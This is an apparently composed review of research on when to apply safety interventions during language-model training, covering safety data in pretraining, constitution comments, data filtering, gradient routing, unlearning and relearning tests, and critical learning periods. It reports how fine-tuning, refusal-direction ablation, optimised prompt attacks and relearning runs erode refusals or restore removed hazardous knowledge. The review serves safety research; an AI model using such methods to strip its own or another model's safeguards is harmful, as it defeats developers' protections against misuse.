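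The tag allows a second way of generating text. Under ordinary sampling, the model picks each token from the ten most probable. SafeBeam instead keeps ten candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to produce the harm tag next. The table gives the safest starting point for each combination of test and method.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
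| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Attacks with optimised text added to the prompt | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Right after pretraining, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. Some exposure to harmful topics, with suitable context, therefore seems to improve safety.

Linear probes separated harmful from safe text most cleanly in the models that started at 0%, especially with the tag, but those models were not the safest under ordinary sampling. As with persona vectors and sycophancy, a clear internal representation did not guarantee the matching behaviour.

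Models that started on safety data earlier also saw more of it, a limitation that Sam and colleagues acknowledge. More safety data did not always help under ordinary sampling, where the 0% start was not the safest. The amount of data is a more plausible explanation for the probe results and most of the SafeBeam results, where the 0% start did best, because that model had also had the most practice at predicting the tag. The reported spread for ordinary sampling comes from generating answers five times, apparently with one pretrained model per condition, so small differences between starting points could be noise.

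Sam and colleagues' results indicate that starting safety interventions at some point is better than never starting, and that waiting until 60% is probably too late for the best protection after benign fine-tuning. Starting at the first token was best mainly with SafeBeam, and even then not against optimised attacks. Later papers tend to cite the experiment more broadly, as showing simply that earlier is better. Minder and colleagues write that earlier safety interventions "produce more robust models", and Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, write that the impact improves the earlier the interventions begin. Sam and colleagues encourage this reading with a similar summary in their abstract.

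### The same comments, early or late

Minder and colleagues controlled the amount of added data much more closely. They wrote a constitution, a set of principles for an AI assistant, and had a language model add a first-person comment to about 10% of the pretraining documents. Each comment responds to the preceding text in light of the constitution. Harmful and harmless documents contributed equal amounts of text to the annotated set. The comments average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the 500 billion training tokens.

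The researchers trained one model with 3 billion weights on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the comments only in midtraining. For the second model, they repeated the annotated documents in midtraining but computed the loss only on the comments. The loss therefore covered the same tokens for both models, although the second model processed the documents twice. Both models then had the same post-training on conversations written to match the character in the comments.

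The early model did better on tests of values. It followed the constitution more closely and was less likely to choose the risky option in dilemmas about AI systems, such as whether to hide fabricated results from a drug trial. Among 16 values, it ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the late model ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models trained without the comments. These models are too small to discuss such dilemmas reliably, so the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the listed options.

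The early model's advantage on the dilemmas was about 4 percentage points with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, and 19 points for the larger model. On the hardest questions about the constitution, the advantage grew from about 7 to 14 points. These results are encouraging for early intervention in still larger models, but they cover only two scales, and model size and training length changed together.

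On jailbreak resistance, however, the late model matched or slightly beat the early one at both scales, and both did better than models trained without the comments. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the comments strengthens the refusals that the model learns in post-training. A third model, trained on the comments throughout pretraining and again in midtraining, did well on both values and jailbreak resistance, though it had twice the exposure to the comments.

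The two matched models still differed in learning rate. The rate fell linearly to zero over the last 10% of the run, so the late model learned from the comments at roughly half the rate the early model had for most of them. This could explain part of the late model's weakness on values, but it can't fully explain the results of midtraining, since the same reduced rate was enough for jailbreak resistance.

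The early model's comments continued until the end of pretraining, as did the safety data in Sam and colleagues' models, so neither experiment tests an early, temporary intervention. Both vary when the data starts but not when it stops. Minder and colleagues suggest a resemblance to critical periods in vision networks, but testing for one would require stopping the comments partway through.

### An early change that post-training can hide

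The early model's values showed up only under the right post-training. When the researchers used the same prompts with ordinary answers instead of answers in the matching character, the early comments no longer gave a particular benefit on the risk dilemmas. Scores on the constitution and on jailbreaks depended much less on this match. Post-training has to connect the assistant to the character that the model learned in pretraining, a process Minder and colleagues call persona binding.

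But some of what the early model learned in pretraining carried over to the assistant without being taught again in post-training. In a separate test, the researchers removed all post-training examples that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited such articles at 21% of its usual rate on average, while a model without the comments never did.

If an early edit has no visible effect on the finished assistant, later training may have erased it, or it may have lasted without post-training making use of it. Researchers would need to try more than one kind of post-training to tell which happened.

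Minder and colleagues then tested benign fine-tuning by training the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Values deteriorated in every model, but the early models kept their lead. The models also refused less often. On a set of direct harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training brought the rate back to about 2% and largely restored the values.

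In the formula ge^(−kt), a change can remain larger after further training because it started larger (a higher g) or because it fades more slowly (a lower k), so a lasting lead is only limited evidence of durability. The late comments had barely changed the models' choices in the dilemmas to begin with, which left almost no effect to fade, so the experiment can't compare k for values introduced early and late. The chemistry training also left the models unable to answer with a single letter, so the researchers had to change how they scored the answers.

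In one test, the researchers did act on a feature, ablating the refusal direction in the finished models. Jailbreak resistance collapsed in all of them, but the early models still scored highest on values. Their values therefore don't depend entirely on the refusal direction, which may be why values and jailbreak resistance behaved so differently under further training.

### Equal after post-training, unequal after fine-tuning

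Feng and colleagues asked whether two models that have learned something equally well can differ in how well they retain it. They trained models on general web text, then on a smaller target dataset, and then fine-tuned them on something else. In one case, the target dataset was text about music, much of it in symbolic notation, and the fine-tuning data was about chemistry. Most of the models had 135 million weights and were trained on about 10 billion tokens, but they also trained a version with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens.

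The researchers varied how much of the target data, which was music text, also appeared during pretraining, from none to one full pass. They then post-trained each model on music until its loss on unseen music text stopped improving. At that point, all the models were about equally good at music. When the models were then trained on chemistry, those that had seen more music in pretraining forgot less of it. The weakest test, which measures performance only at the end of post-training, would have missed this effect of early exposure.

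Models that saw music early in this experiment also saw more of it overall, so in a second experiment the researchers gave every model exactly one pass through the music data, divided between pretraining and post-training. Moving more of the data into pretraining made the model worse at music after post-training but better at music after it was then trained on chemistry.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes. But they also report that retention kept improving as the share of music in pretraining rose, which would favour putting all of it there if retention were the only goal. Concentrated late training fits the target more closely, while early exposure helps the model retain what it has learned. The evidence for this trade-off is clearer than the evidence for any particular split.

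The benefit appeared in all four combinations of target and final stage tested with the small models. At 1 billion weights, the one exception was FLAN, a collection of instruction-following tasks. With FLAN as the target, early exposure did not noticeably improve the trade-off between keeping the old skill and learning the new one, though it did help with a newer instruction dataset that includes some safety examples. The exception matters because following instructions is closer to a safety behaviour than knowing about music is. The researchers also measured loss instead of behaviour, so a retained skill here means that the model still predicts such text well, which does not show whether it would still refuse when it should.

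They found a related pattern in a public model with 7 billion weights, which they fine-tuned on chemistry after its post-training. The model forgot post-training examples less if its pretrained version already predicted them well. Among examples that the post-trained model predicted equally well, it forgot these familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. They didn't vary the timing here, and familiar examples may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the finding from small models isn't limited to them.

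### Why an early skill might survive

Feng and colleagues explain their results with a two-layer linear network, the same kind of model that Fel and colleagues used for ablation. A simplified version follows one feature at a time. Let σ be how strongly the network uses the feature, s the strength that best fits the target data, and c how much the feature varies in the data at the current stage. If both layers contribute equally, gradient descent changes σ at the rate

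dσ/dt = 2cσ(s − σ)

Because σ appears on the right-hand side, a feature that has barely formed grows very slowly at first. If the feature never varies in the current data, c is zero and σ does not change.

For example, a feature of musical notation might occur in the music data but not in ordinary web text or chemistry data, with s = 1 and σ starting at 0.0001. If music makes up 5% of pretraining, c is 0.05 and σ reaches its full value of 1 after 200 units of time. Without the music, c is zero and σ is still 0.0001 when pretraining ends. Post-training on music alone then raises c to 1, but σ reaches only 0.04 after 3 units of time.

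A network without the specialised feature can still improve at music by adjusting features that music shares with other text. These are already strong, so they change quickly. But chemistry uses the same features and needs different values for them, so fine-tuning on chemistry overwrites the adjustment. In the network trained on music early, part of the skill is in the specialised feature, which stays intact because chemistry data never activate it.

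The full proof assumes that an unlearned feature has a strength of exactly zero, so no amount of post-training can create it. In the example above, by contrast, 10 units of post-training would be enough. A real network might therefore be able to form the feature late, unless its shared features already fit the data, leaving little training signal to form it. BERT's competing strategy may have blocked its grammatical structure in a similar way.

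For safety, the key assumption is that c is zero in the final stage. That may be reasonable for music followed by chemistry, but it is much less reasonable for sycophancy, because ordinary conversations are full of opinions that a model could flatter. If later data activate the feature and reward more flattery, σ moves towards the new target, however early the model learned the old one. The theory explains why early changes might survive unrelated fine-tuning, but it gives no reason to expect them to survive deliberate retraining of the behaviour.

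### Scarce data can favour a late start

Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, also recommend adding specialised data early. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, with or without a small share of text about music, chemistry or mathematical proofs, and then fine-tuned it on the same specialised text. Each of the three datasets had about 300 million tokens, so making one of them 5% of the pretraining data meant repeating it roughly 33 times.

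Early mixing reduced the final loss on unseen specialised text by 0.8% to 2.0%. These reductions are small, but for music the standard recipe needed 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens to reach the same loss. The models with early mixing also forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning because they had less left to learn.

The early models saw the specialised text many more times, but the extra exposure alone is unlikely to explain the gain. The researchers fine-tuned every model on that text until its loss on unseen text stopped falling. Overfitting set in after about five passes, so more repetition during fine-tuning would not have helped the other models catch up.

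The effect of adding specialised data early is harder to separate from the effect of diluting it. In pretraining, general text surrounds each specialised passage, which seems to limit overfitting. The researchers also diluted the fine-tuning data with 10% or 20% general text, and mixing specialised data in early still worked better. But those fine-tuning mixtures were at least 80% specialised text, compared with at most 5% in the main pretraining runs.

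One of their comparisons comes closer to isolating timing, and it favours the late start. The researchers took a model that had read 180 billion tokens of general text and made music 1% of the last 20 billion, using a smaller music dataset of 30 million tokens. After fine-tuning, this model did better than any of the models that had music from the beginning. One of those early models had music as 0.1% of all 200 billion tokens, so it and the late model both read 200 million tokens of music before fine-tuning, or nearly seven passes through the dataset.

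The learning rate can't explain the difference between the two models, because it followed a schedule designed for 2 trillion tokens and was still within about 2% of its peak when the run ended. Baek and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting from repetition, but both models had the same number of repetitions, so that can't fully explain it. With only 3 million tokens of music, even the model that started on the music late overfitted.

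Their advice to add specialised data "as early in training as possible" therefore holds for their larger datasets but not for every dataset they tested. A developer with only a small set of safety examples might do better to hold them back until late in pretraining. However, the experiment provides little evidence about durability, because fine-tuning used the same specialised text and no later stage was designed to displace what the model had learned from it.

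### What early data cost later learning

Early training can also make later training less effective. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) calls this effect primacy bias. It measures the effect by training two networks on different data, then training both on the same data and comparing their final performance on a chosen task.

The experiments began with small image classifiers. Some networks spent 30,000 updates learning random labels for real images, while others started on the real task. All of them then had 120,000 updates, three-quarters of them on the real task. Early training had a lasting effect on the narrow networks. Those that had begun with random labels stayed less accurate, even though they could no longer reproduce most of those labels. Wide networks were about equally accurate either way. They also reused fewer of the units that had been most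 active in the first phase, which may have made it easier for them to learn something new.

The language models had 100 million, 500 million or 1 billion weights. In the first half of training, each model read either English or one other kind of text (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). In the second half, all of them read three parts English to one part of the other text. At every size, models that began with the other text finished with a higher loss on English.

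But those models were also trained on much less English, which made up 37.5% of their training, compared with 87.5% for the models that began with it. Harwani and Zheng consider each half long enough for learning to have largely levelled off. Still, the model with 1 billion weights was trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes of text, which is very little for its size. This difference in English probably explains at least part of the gap.

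Their remedy, exposure therapy, replaces 30% of all updates with updates on a fixed sample of the later data. It lowered the loss on English and the average loss over both kinds of text. Here again the amount of exposure changed as well as its timing, since English rose from 37.5% to about 56% of training. The extra exposure also continued to the end of training, because nobody knows when the most receptive period ends. The result supports mixing in some later data from the start, but it doesn't show that the early exposure caused the improvement.

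Exposure therapy also helped in the more usual order, with English first. The researchers then removed English from the second half for the smallest model. Without that English, exposure therapy made little difference to how well the model learned code and mathematics, but it still helped with German and Finnish and reduced how much English the model forgot.

That last result fits with the other two data-mixing studies, by Feng and colleagues and by Baek and colleagues, which both found that early exposure to the target data protected general knowledge when the model later specialised. If the same holds for safety, developers who know roughly what data later training will use could include a little of it early, so that the later stage disturbs the model less. None of these studies tested whether early exposure would protect a safety behaviour or a feature-level edit.

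The studies disagree about whether training order matters less at larger scale. The image experiments suggest that it matters less as networks grow, but Baek and colleagues found that the benefit of early data grew with model size, and Minder and colleagues found a much larger advantage for early comments at their larger scale. These findings may be compatible, because the wide image classifiers had spare capacity, whereas language models usually have far more to learn than they can store. Harwani and Zheng found that their language models remained sensitive to order up to 1 billion weights. Whether the largest current models have enough spare capacity to avoid the effect is unknown.

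The table lists what each study varied and what remained after later training.

| Study | What the researchers timed | What they held fixed | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues | Start of safety data: 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining | Total tokens and later training, but not the dose | Safety after benign fine-tuning: best from about 20% with ordinary sampling, from 0% with SafeBeam |
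| Minder and colleagues | Comments throughout pretraining or only in midtraining | Tokens that carried loss, and post-training | The early models' lead on values; refusal only with replayed safety data |
| Feng and colleagues | Share of target data moved into pretraining | Total target data, in one experiment | Skill on the target data, better with early exposure |
| Baek and colleagues | Specialised data from the start, late in pretraining or only in fine-tuning | Total pretraining tokens, but usually not the dose | General knowledge, better with early mixing; no later stage tested the specialised skill |
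| Harwani and Zheng | Which kind of text came first | Total updates and the second half of training, but not the dose | Higher loss on English in models that met it late |

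## Relearning tests: removal during pretraining against removal afterwards

In a relearning test, researchers remove a capability from a model, train the model on relevant data, and count the steps or tokens it needs to regain the capability. This is the strongest of the four tests of durability. Capabilities kept out during pretraining usually take much longer to appear than capabilities removed afterwards take to return. This is weaker evidence for intervening early than it appears, because the models treated during pretraining mostly never learned the capability that the others learned and then lost.

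*SHRED* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, separates old knowledge from new learning by training two models on the same 40 examples for 200 steps, one that has unlearned the subject and one that never saw it. The gain in the model that never saw the subject shows how much the examples teach by themselves. If the unlearned model gains more, its weights probably still hold some of the old knowledge. Studies differ in how much retraining they allow and in what they count as recovery, so comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

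### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) filtered out text related to hazardous biology, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, or 8% to 9% of documents. When the models had to answer biology questions without seeing the options side by side, the filtered model scored 24%, about chance, compared with 36% for an unfiltered model. Scores on general tests hardly changed.

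The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training, or about 305 million tokens, on the subject filtered out of their pretraining data. This was more than ten times what existing late safeguards could withstand, though only about 0.06% of the amount of text used in pretraining. The late safeguard in this experiment was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text no longer produces its usual activations. It quickly stopped working even under benign fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles, while the same fine-tuning left the filtered models' scores unchanged. However, filtered models could still use hazardous information that appeared in the prompt, and circuit breaking made this harder.

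Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared three filters, each active throughout pretraining:

- dropping whole documents that a classifier marked as medical;
- keeping every document but computing no loss on its medical tokens;
- computing no loss on those tokens and also replacing them with a placeholder, so that the model never read them.

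Their late method was RMU, which fine-tunes a model to turn its activations on unwanted text towards a random direction while preserving its activations on other text. In models with 1.8 billion weights, they measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. Dropping documents made models need 1.5 times as much text as RMU did, ignoring the loss 3 times as much, and replacing the tokens 13 times as much. RMU's disadvantage grew with model size.

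The model treated with RMU began with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models did, but its loss fell almost immediately. Poor performance straight after removal is therefore weak evidence that the removal will last.

The three filters also differed greatly in durability, although all of them acted over the same period. The effect of replacing tokens lasted almost nine times as long as that of dropping documents. A model that could still read medical words could learn something about them from context, even if those words were excluded from the training loss. The differences in durability here depended on how much the model had learned.

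The filtered models still had the feature that marks a text as medical. A linear probe could separate medical tokens from others almost as well in these models as in the unfiltered one. After refusal training, the model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary requests. A model can therefore detect a subject and learn to refuse questions about it even with very little knowledge of it.

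These results may not carry over to traits such as sycophancy. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. They tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found no consistent advantage over unfiltered models under fine-tuning. Sam and colleagues' results for the model trained only on safe text also suggest this limit. A list of terms can't remove flattery, because it appears in too many kinds of text and depends too much on context.

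### Collecting the knowledge in one place and deleting it

Filtering fails to catch whatever the developers fail to label. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, instead lets the model read all the data but controls which weights learn from it. Their method for removing a capability has three steps:

1. Expand: add extra neurons to some of the layers.
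2. Route: train the model from scratch. On labelled tokens, the extra neurons learn as usual, while the original neurons in those layers learn at a reduced rate, or even a negative one. On all other tokens, everything learns normally.
3. Ablate: delete the extra neurons, then fine-tune briefly on other data to repair the damage.

The marked part of the network also collects related knowledge that nobody labelled, an effect called absorption. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of the activations. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

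A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct output is 1 and the model's output is a + b, where a comes from the marked weights and b from the rest. With a squared-error loss, each example pushes the weights it can change in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − a − b. Labelled examples change only a, and unlabelled ones change both. If a share m of the examples is unlabelled, then

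da/dt = 1 − a − b

db/dt = m(1 − a − b)

If the weights start at zero, training ends with b = m/(1 + m). If a fifth of the examples are unlabelled, b ends at one sixth, and deleting the marked weights removes the other five sixths. If the developers had filtered out the labelled examples instead, the unlabelled ones would eventually have raised b to 1. Absorption works because the marked weights already fit most of the unlabelled data, leaving little for the other weights to learn.

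Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined this into selective gradient masking. To remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in every block, and treated three kinds of article differently.

| Articles | Active weights | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
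| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| A tenth of the other articles | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| The remaining articles | All | All |

The earlier method blocked gradients at the activations, which also changed the gradients for the rest of the network and let some knowledge leak into the wrong weights. Selective masking calculates every gradient normally, then sets the gradients for the unreserved weights to zero before the update. The training described in the second row of the table teaches the model to work without the reserved weights, so setting them to zero after training does little damage to its knowledge of other subjects.

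To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on stories in English and Spanish and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The unreserved weights learned only about as much Spanish from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest in this test had only 64 million weights.

In the Wikipedia experiment, the model treated with RMU recovered its knowledge of biology after 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology text. The model whose reserved weights were deleted needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens. A model trained on data filtered to remove biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science also needed 350 steps, and one trained with only biology filtered out needed 325.

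Some of this resistance may arise because selective masking weakened the model overall, and a weaker model may learn anything more slowly. The model became slightly worse on other subjects, as if it had been trained with about 5% less compute. General damage was a larger problem in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, where gradient routing resisted relearning no better than RMU when they labelled all the relevant stories and corrected for that damage.

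Both methods start routing at the first step of pretraining but delete the knowledge only at the end, after the model has learned the subject. With filtering, the intervention and the removal happen together. A late deletion can therefore last about as long as filtering if training has already put the knowledge somewhere developers can find it.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer form of routing in models with up to 5 billion weights. Each of four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp) had its own removable module. After relearning on about half a million tokens, models with a module removed stayed close to models trained on filtered data. In models with 800 million weights, the same relearning mostly reversed the effects of a late unlearning method that trains the model to make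 uninformative predictions.

They also trained a model without any of the four subjects and then taught it each one through a separate LoRA adapter. Removing an adapter lasted about as well as deleting a module trained from the start. Each subject was added and removed late, but the shared weights had never learned it. Early routing separated the subjects better when only half the data carried labels. With a module deleted, the model knew as much about that module's subject as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for both filtering and adapters.

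### How quickly unlearned knowledge returns

Unlearning applied after pretraining can fail even when no one tries to undo it. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that fine-tuning language models on harmless data can restore knowledge that was supposedly removed, even when the data contains none of the forgotten examples. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites the same problem in image models. Most unlearning methods lost their effect when training continued on the retained images, whereas models retrained without the forgotten images still had no knowledge of them.

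*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) scored how accessible forgotten knowledge still was in the activations of various unlearned models. Models with higher scores tended to recover the knowledge in fewer steps (rank correlation −0.70), but the score could not predict which individual facts would return. This may be because unlearning disables a shared mechanism for retrieving facts and leaves the facts themselves in place, so repairing the mechanism restores many of them together.

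Newer unlearning methods resist relearning better. Throughout a relearning run on 1% of the full dataset, the best variant in *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) stayed close to a model that had never seen the data. With the method in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), forgotten facts did not resurface after benign fine-tuning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) slowed recovery compared with older methods but fell short of retraining, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reduced how much forgotten information returned. Late unlearning is therefore not always fragile, but none of these results shows that it can withstand anything close to the 305 million tokens used in *Deep Ignorance*.

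### Does late unlearning reach the same features as retraining?

The usual standard for unlearning is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) shows why matching that model's answers is not enough. Suppose a network's output is ⟨w, z⟩, where z is its last activation and w is the readout. A gradient step on w for one image changes the output for another in proportion to the inner product of their activations. Two networks that currently agree will therefore keep agreeing after such steps only if these inner products match.

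For example, the retrained network might represent two images as (1, 0) and (0, 1), with readout weights w = (1, 1), while the unlearned network represents both as (1, 0), with w = (1, 0). Both networks output 1 for both images. If we then train each readout until its output for the first image falls to 0.9, the retrained network still outputs 1 for the second image, but the unlearned one outputs 0.9.

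Deleting data can even require a model to learn features it never had. Dolgova and colleagues analyse a small network whose full training data contain a simple shortcut and a more complex pattern. The pattern points one way in the examples to be deleted and the opposite way in the rest, so its effects cancel out and the network learns only the shortcut. Once those examples are deleted, however few they are, the pattern becomes useful and a retrained network comes to rely on it. When the deleted group is small, unlearning by training on random labels for those examples leaves the network relying mainly on the shortcut. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on those examples, eventually reaches the right balance but can take almost as long as retraining.

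They then tested eight post-training removal methods on image classifiers, with a fifth of the training data deleted. Most did well on standard tests, but none closely recovered the retrained networks' features on the deleted images. One method barely changed the original features, while others changed them a lot without bringing them much closer to those of the retrained networks.

To test the effects of the mismatch, Dolgova and colleagues froze the activations and trained a new readout on data that included half of the deleted images. Among the methods that had moved away from the original features, those with a larger mismatch differed more from retraining in their accuracy on the deleted images. For one method, adding the missing features and removing the surplus ones brought its behaviour closer to that of the retrained networks, so the mismatch was probably part of the cause. Accuracy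 could be higher or lower than after retraining, so the wrong features do not always make forgotten material return faster.

### Absence or suppression?

Late unlearning fades faster than filtering, possibly because a trained network has become too rigid for deep changes, which would be an effect of timing. Another possible explanation is that unlearning only suppresses knowledge that is still in the weights, much as an ablation in Fel and colleagues' linear network leaves the original encoding unchanged.

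In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence that unlearning after pretraining suppresses a capability rather than erasing it. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. They also trained a third model to copy the same predictions, starting from random weights that had never stored Korean. It behaved like the formerly bilingual model before the Korean training, but it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

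Removing a capability after pretraining may last if developers first apply a standard unlearning method and then use distillation, which trains a fresh network to copy the unlearned model's predictions. In some of the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the fresh network relearned the capability about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The method worked less well when the initial unlearning was poor.

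A cheaper version starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. If θ is the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise, the copy's weights are

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where α sets how much of the old weights to replace and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the weights stay as they are, and with α = β = 1 they are completely random. Larger values of α made the capability slower to return but required more training to repair the copy. At its strongest, the method matched filtering with 60% to 80% of the compute of retraining, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. A mild version, with α = 0.25, also slowed the return of hazardous knowledge in a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88% on average.

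Distillation into a fresh network could be considered an early intervention, because the new network never learns the unwanted capability. The partly damaged copies are harder to classify this way, since they keep some of their old weights and the removal still becomes somewhat more durable. Both cases fit the suppression account, in which a capability returns quickly to the extent that the weights still contain it. After pretraining, developers can still reduce how much of the capability the weights contain, but doing so thoroughly takes much of the compute that retraining would.

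Filtering is therefore a poor guide to early edits in general. A filtered model has nothing to rebuild, whereas a model whose sycophancy is ablated early in pretraining would normally keep training on data that teach it. The values that Minder and colleagues taught early kept their lead after fine-tuning, but that is a third case, in which the model had to retain something it had learned.

None of these experiments varied when filtering or routing began or ended during pretraining. A test for a time-sensitive window would have to vary this and also match how much of the knowledge remained in the weights after each removal. If early removal still lasted longer, timing itself would matter.

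## Critical learning periods in artificial networks

Experiments on image classifiers provide the best evidence that a temporary disturbance can do lasting harm early in training and almost none later. Some of them vary when the disturbance starts but keep its length fixed, which the filtering and routing studies did not do. However, they disturb the images or the general training method rather than a chosen feature, so they are only indirect evidence about feature-level edits.

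### Blurred images, then sharp ones

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks to sort photographs into ten categories. In the first part of training, they shrank each image from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged it again, which blurred it much as a cataract would. They then trained every network on the sharp images for another 160 epochs, however long the blur had lasted.

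If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered. In the worst cases, its error rate was about three times that of a network trained only on sharp images.

A longer blur also ends later, so this experiment can't separate duration from timing. In a second experiment, Achille and colleagues blurred the images for 40 epochs, starting at different epochs. The harm was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly. A blur that began much later did little or no harm. The learning rate fell by 3% every epoch, so later blurs also had a smaller effective dose. But a blur at the very start had the largest dose and did less harm than one that began around epoch 30, so dose can't be the whole explanation.

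The first experiment gave similar results with other types of network, another set of images and a different version of gradient descent. The damage was greater in deeper networks.

### Which disturbances leave lasting damage?

Turning the images upside down or shuffling the category labels had no lasting effect, and networks recovered quickly once normal training resumed. Replacing the images with random noise did some lasting harm, but less than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the photographs.

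Achille and colleagues suggest that blurred images train the network as if images had no fine detail. Its first layer learns to detect only smooth patterns, and if the blur ends too late, it never learns to detect fine ones. An upside-down photograph still contains the same kinds of edges and textures, so the network can adapt without rebuilding its early layers.

A trait like sycophancy therefore probably wouldn't have a critical period of the same kind. A model prevented from flattering its users would still learn grammar, facts and how to represent other people's opinions, so it would have most of what it needs to start flattering them later. In that respect, suppressing sycophancy is probably more like shuffling the labels than blurring the images.

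### How permanent is the damage?

The falling learning rate may also have made the damage look more permanent than it was. After 100 epochs of blur, the rate had fallen to about 5% of its starting value (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the network had to recover in very small steps. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) repeated the experiment and found the same loss of accuracy. Resetting the learning rate to its original value when the blur ended nearly eliminated that loss.

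Achille and colleagues also found a critical period when they kept the learning rate constant, so learning rate decay is not essential. But their constant rate was only a fiftieth of the usual starting rate, so the networks still had to recover in small steps. An early change that seems settled may therefore be easier to reverse if a later stage of training raises the learning rate again.

Pawlak also tried corrupting the images in only some categories. The trained network then confused those categories with the others, often assigning normal images to them. Pawlak warns that such damage is harder to notice and responds less well to a higher learning rate. A feature-level edit is similarly narrow, so its lasting side effects might not show up in an average score.

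### Fisher information as a marker

Achille and colleagues looked for a sign of the critical period inside the network, using a quantity called Fisher information. It measures how strongly a network's predictions depend on its weights. For a single weight w, it is

F = E[(∂ log p(y|x)/∂w)²]

where x is an image from the training data and y is a label drawn at random from the network's own predicted probabilities p. If w changes by a small amount δ, the predictions change in proportion to Fδ². A weight with low Fisher information can therefore change without much effect, while one with high Fisher information is an important connection. Adding up F over all the weights gives a measure for the whole network.

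A toy network with two weights shows how this total can rise and then fall. Suppose the probability of the correct label is p = 1/(1 + e^(−ab)), where a and b are the weights of two successive layers. The total Fisher information is then

p(1 − p)(a² + b²)

When both weights are 0.1, this comes to 0.005, because each layer has little effect while the other is weak. It rises to 0.39 when both weights are 1, then falls to 0.002 when both are 3, because the network is then so confident that small changes to the weights barely affect its output.

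In the image classifiers too, Fisher information rose steeply in the first epochs, then fell while accuracy was still slowly improving. The harm done by a short period of blurred images rose and fell at about the same times. Achille and colleagues interpret the rise as the period when the network forms its main connections, and the fall as a consolidation that leaves it less able to reorganise. In normal training, the most important connections were in the middle layers, but after a long period of blurred images they were in the upper layers and stayed there when training switched to sharp images.

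The match in timing is striking, but it is a correlation, and high Fisher information can accompany good or bad results. Blurring raised Fisher information and made networks worse, but in the regularisation experiments described next, networks with a higher peak did better. Total Fisher information also covers every weight in the network, so it can't show when a particular feature has settled.

### Regularising for only part of training

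The closest classic parallel to a temporary penalty on a feature is in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019). They studied weight decay, which penalises large weights, and data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the training images. Both are standard ways of helping a network do well on new images.

Networks trained for 200 epochs performed as well with weight decay in only the first 100 epochs as with weight decay throughout. Omitting it from the first 50 epochs raised the error rate from 5% to 7%, even though it was used for the rest of training. Golatkar and colleagues also applied weight decay for just 50 epochs, starting at different points. The table compares the gain in accuracy with the dose of weight decay, which is again weighted by a learning rate that fell 3% per epoch.

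| Weight decay begins | Gain over no weight decay | Dose relative to the earliest start |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 0 | 1.92 points | 100% |
| Epoch 25 | 1.39 points | 47% |
| Epoch 50 | 0.24 points | 22% |

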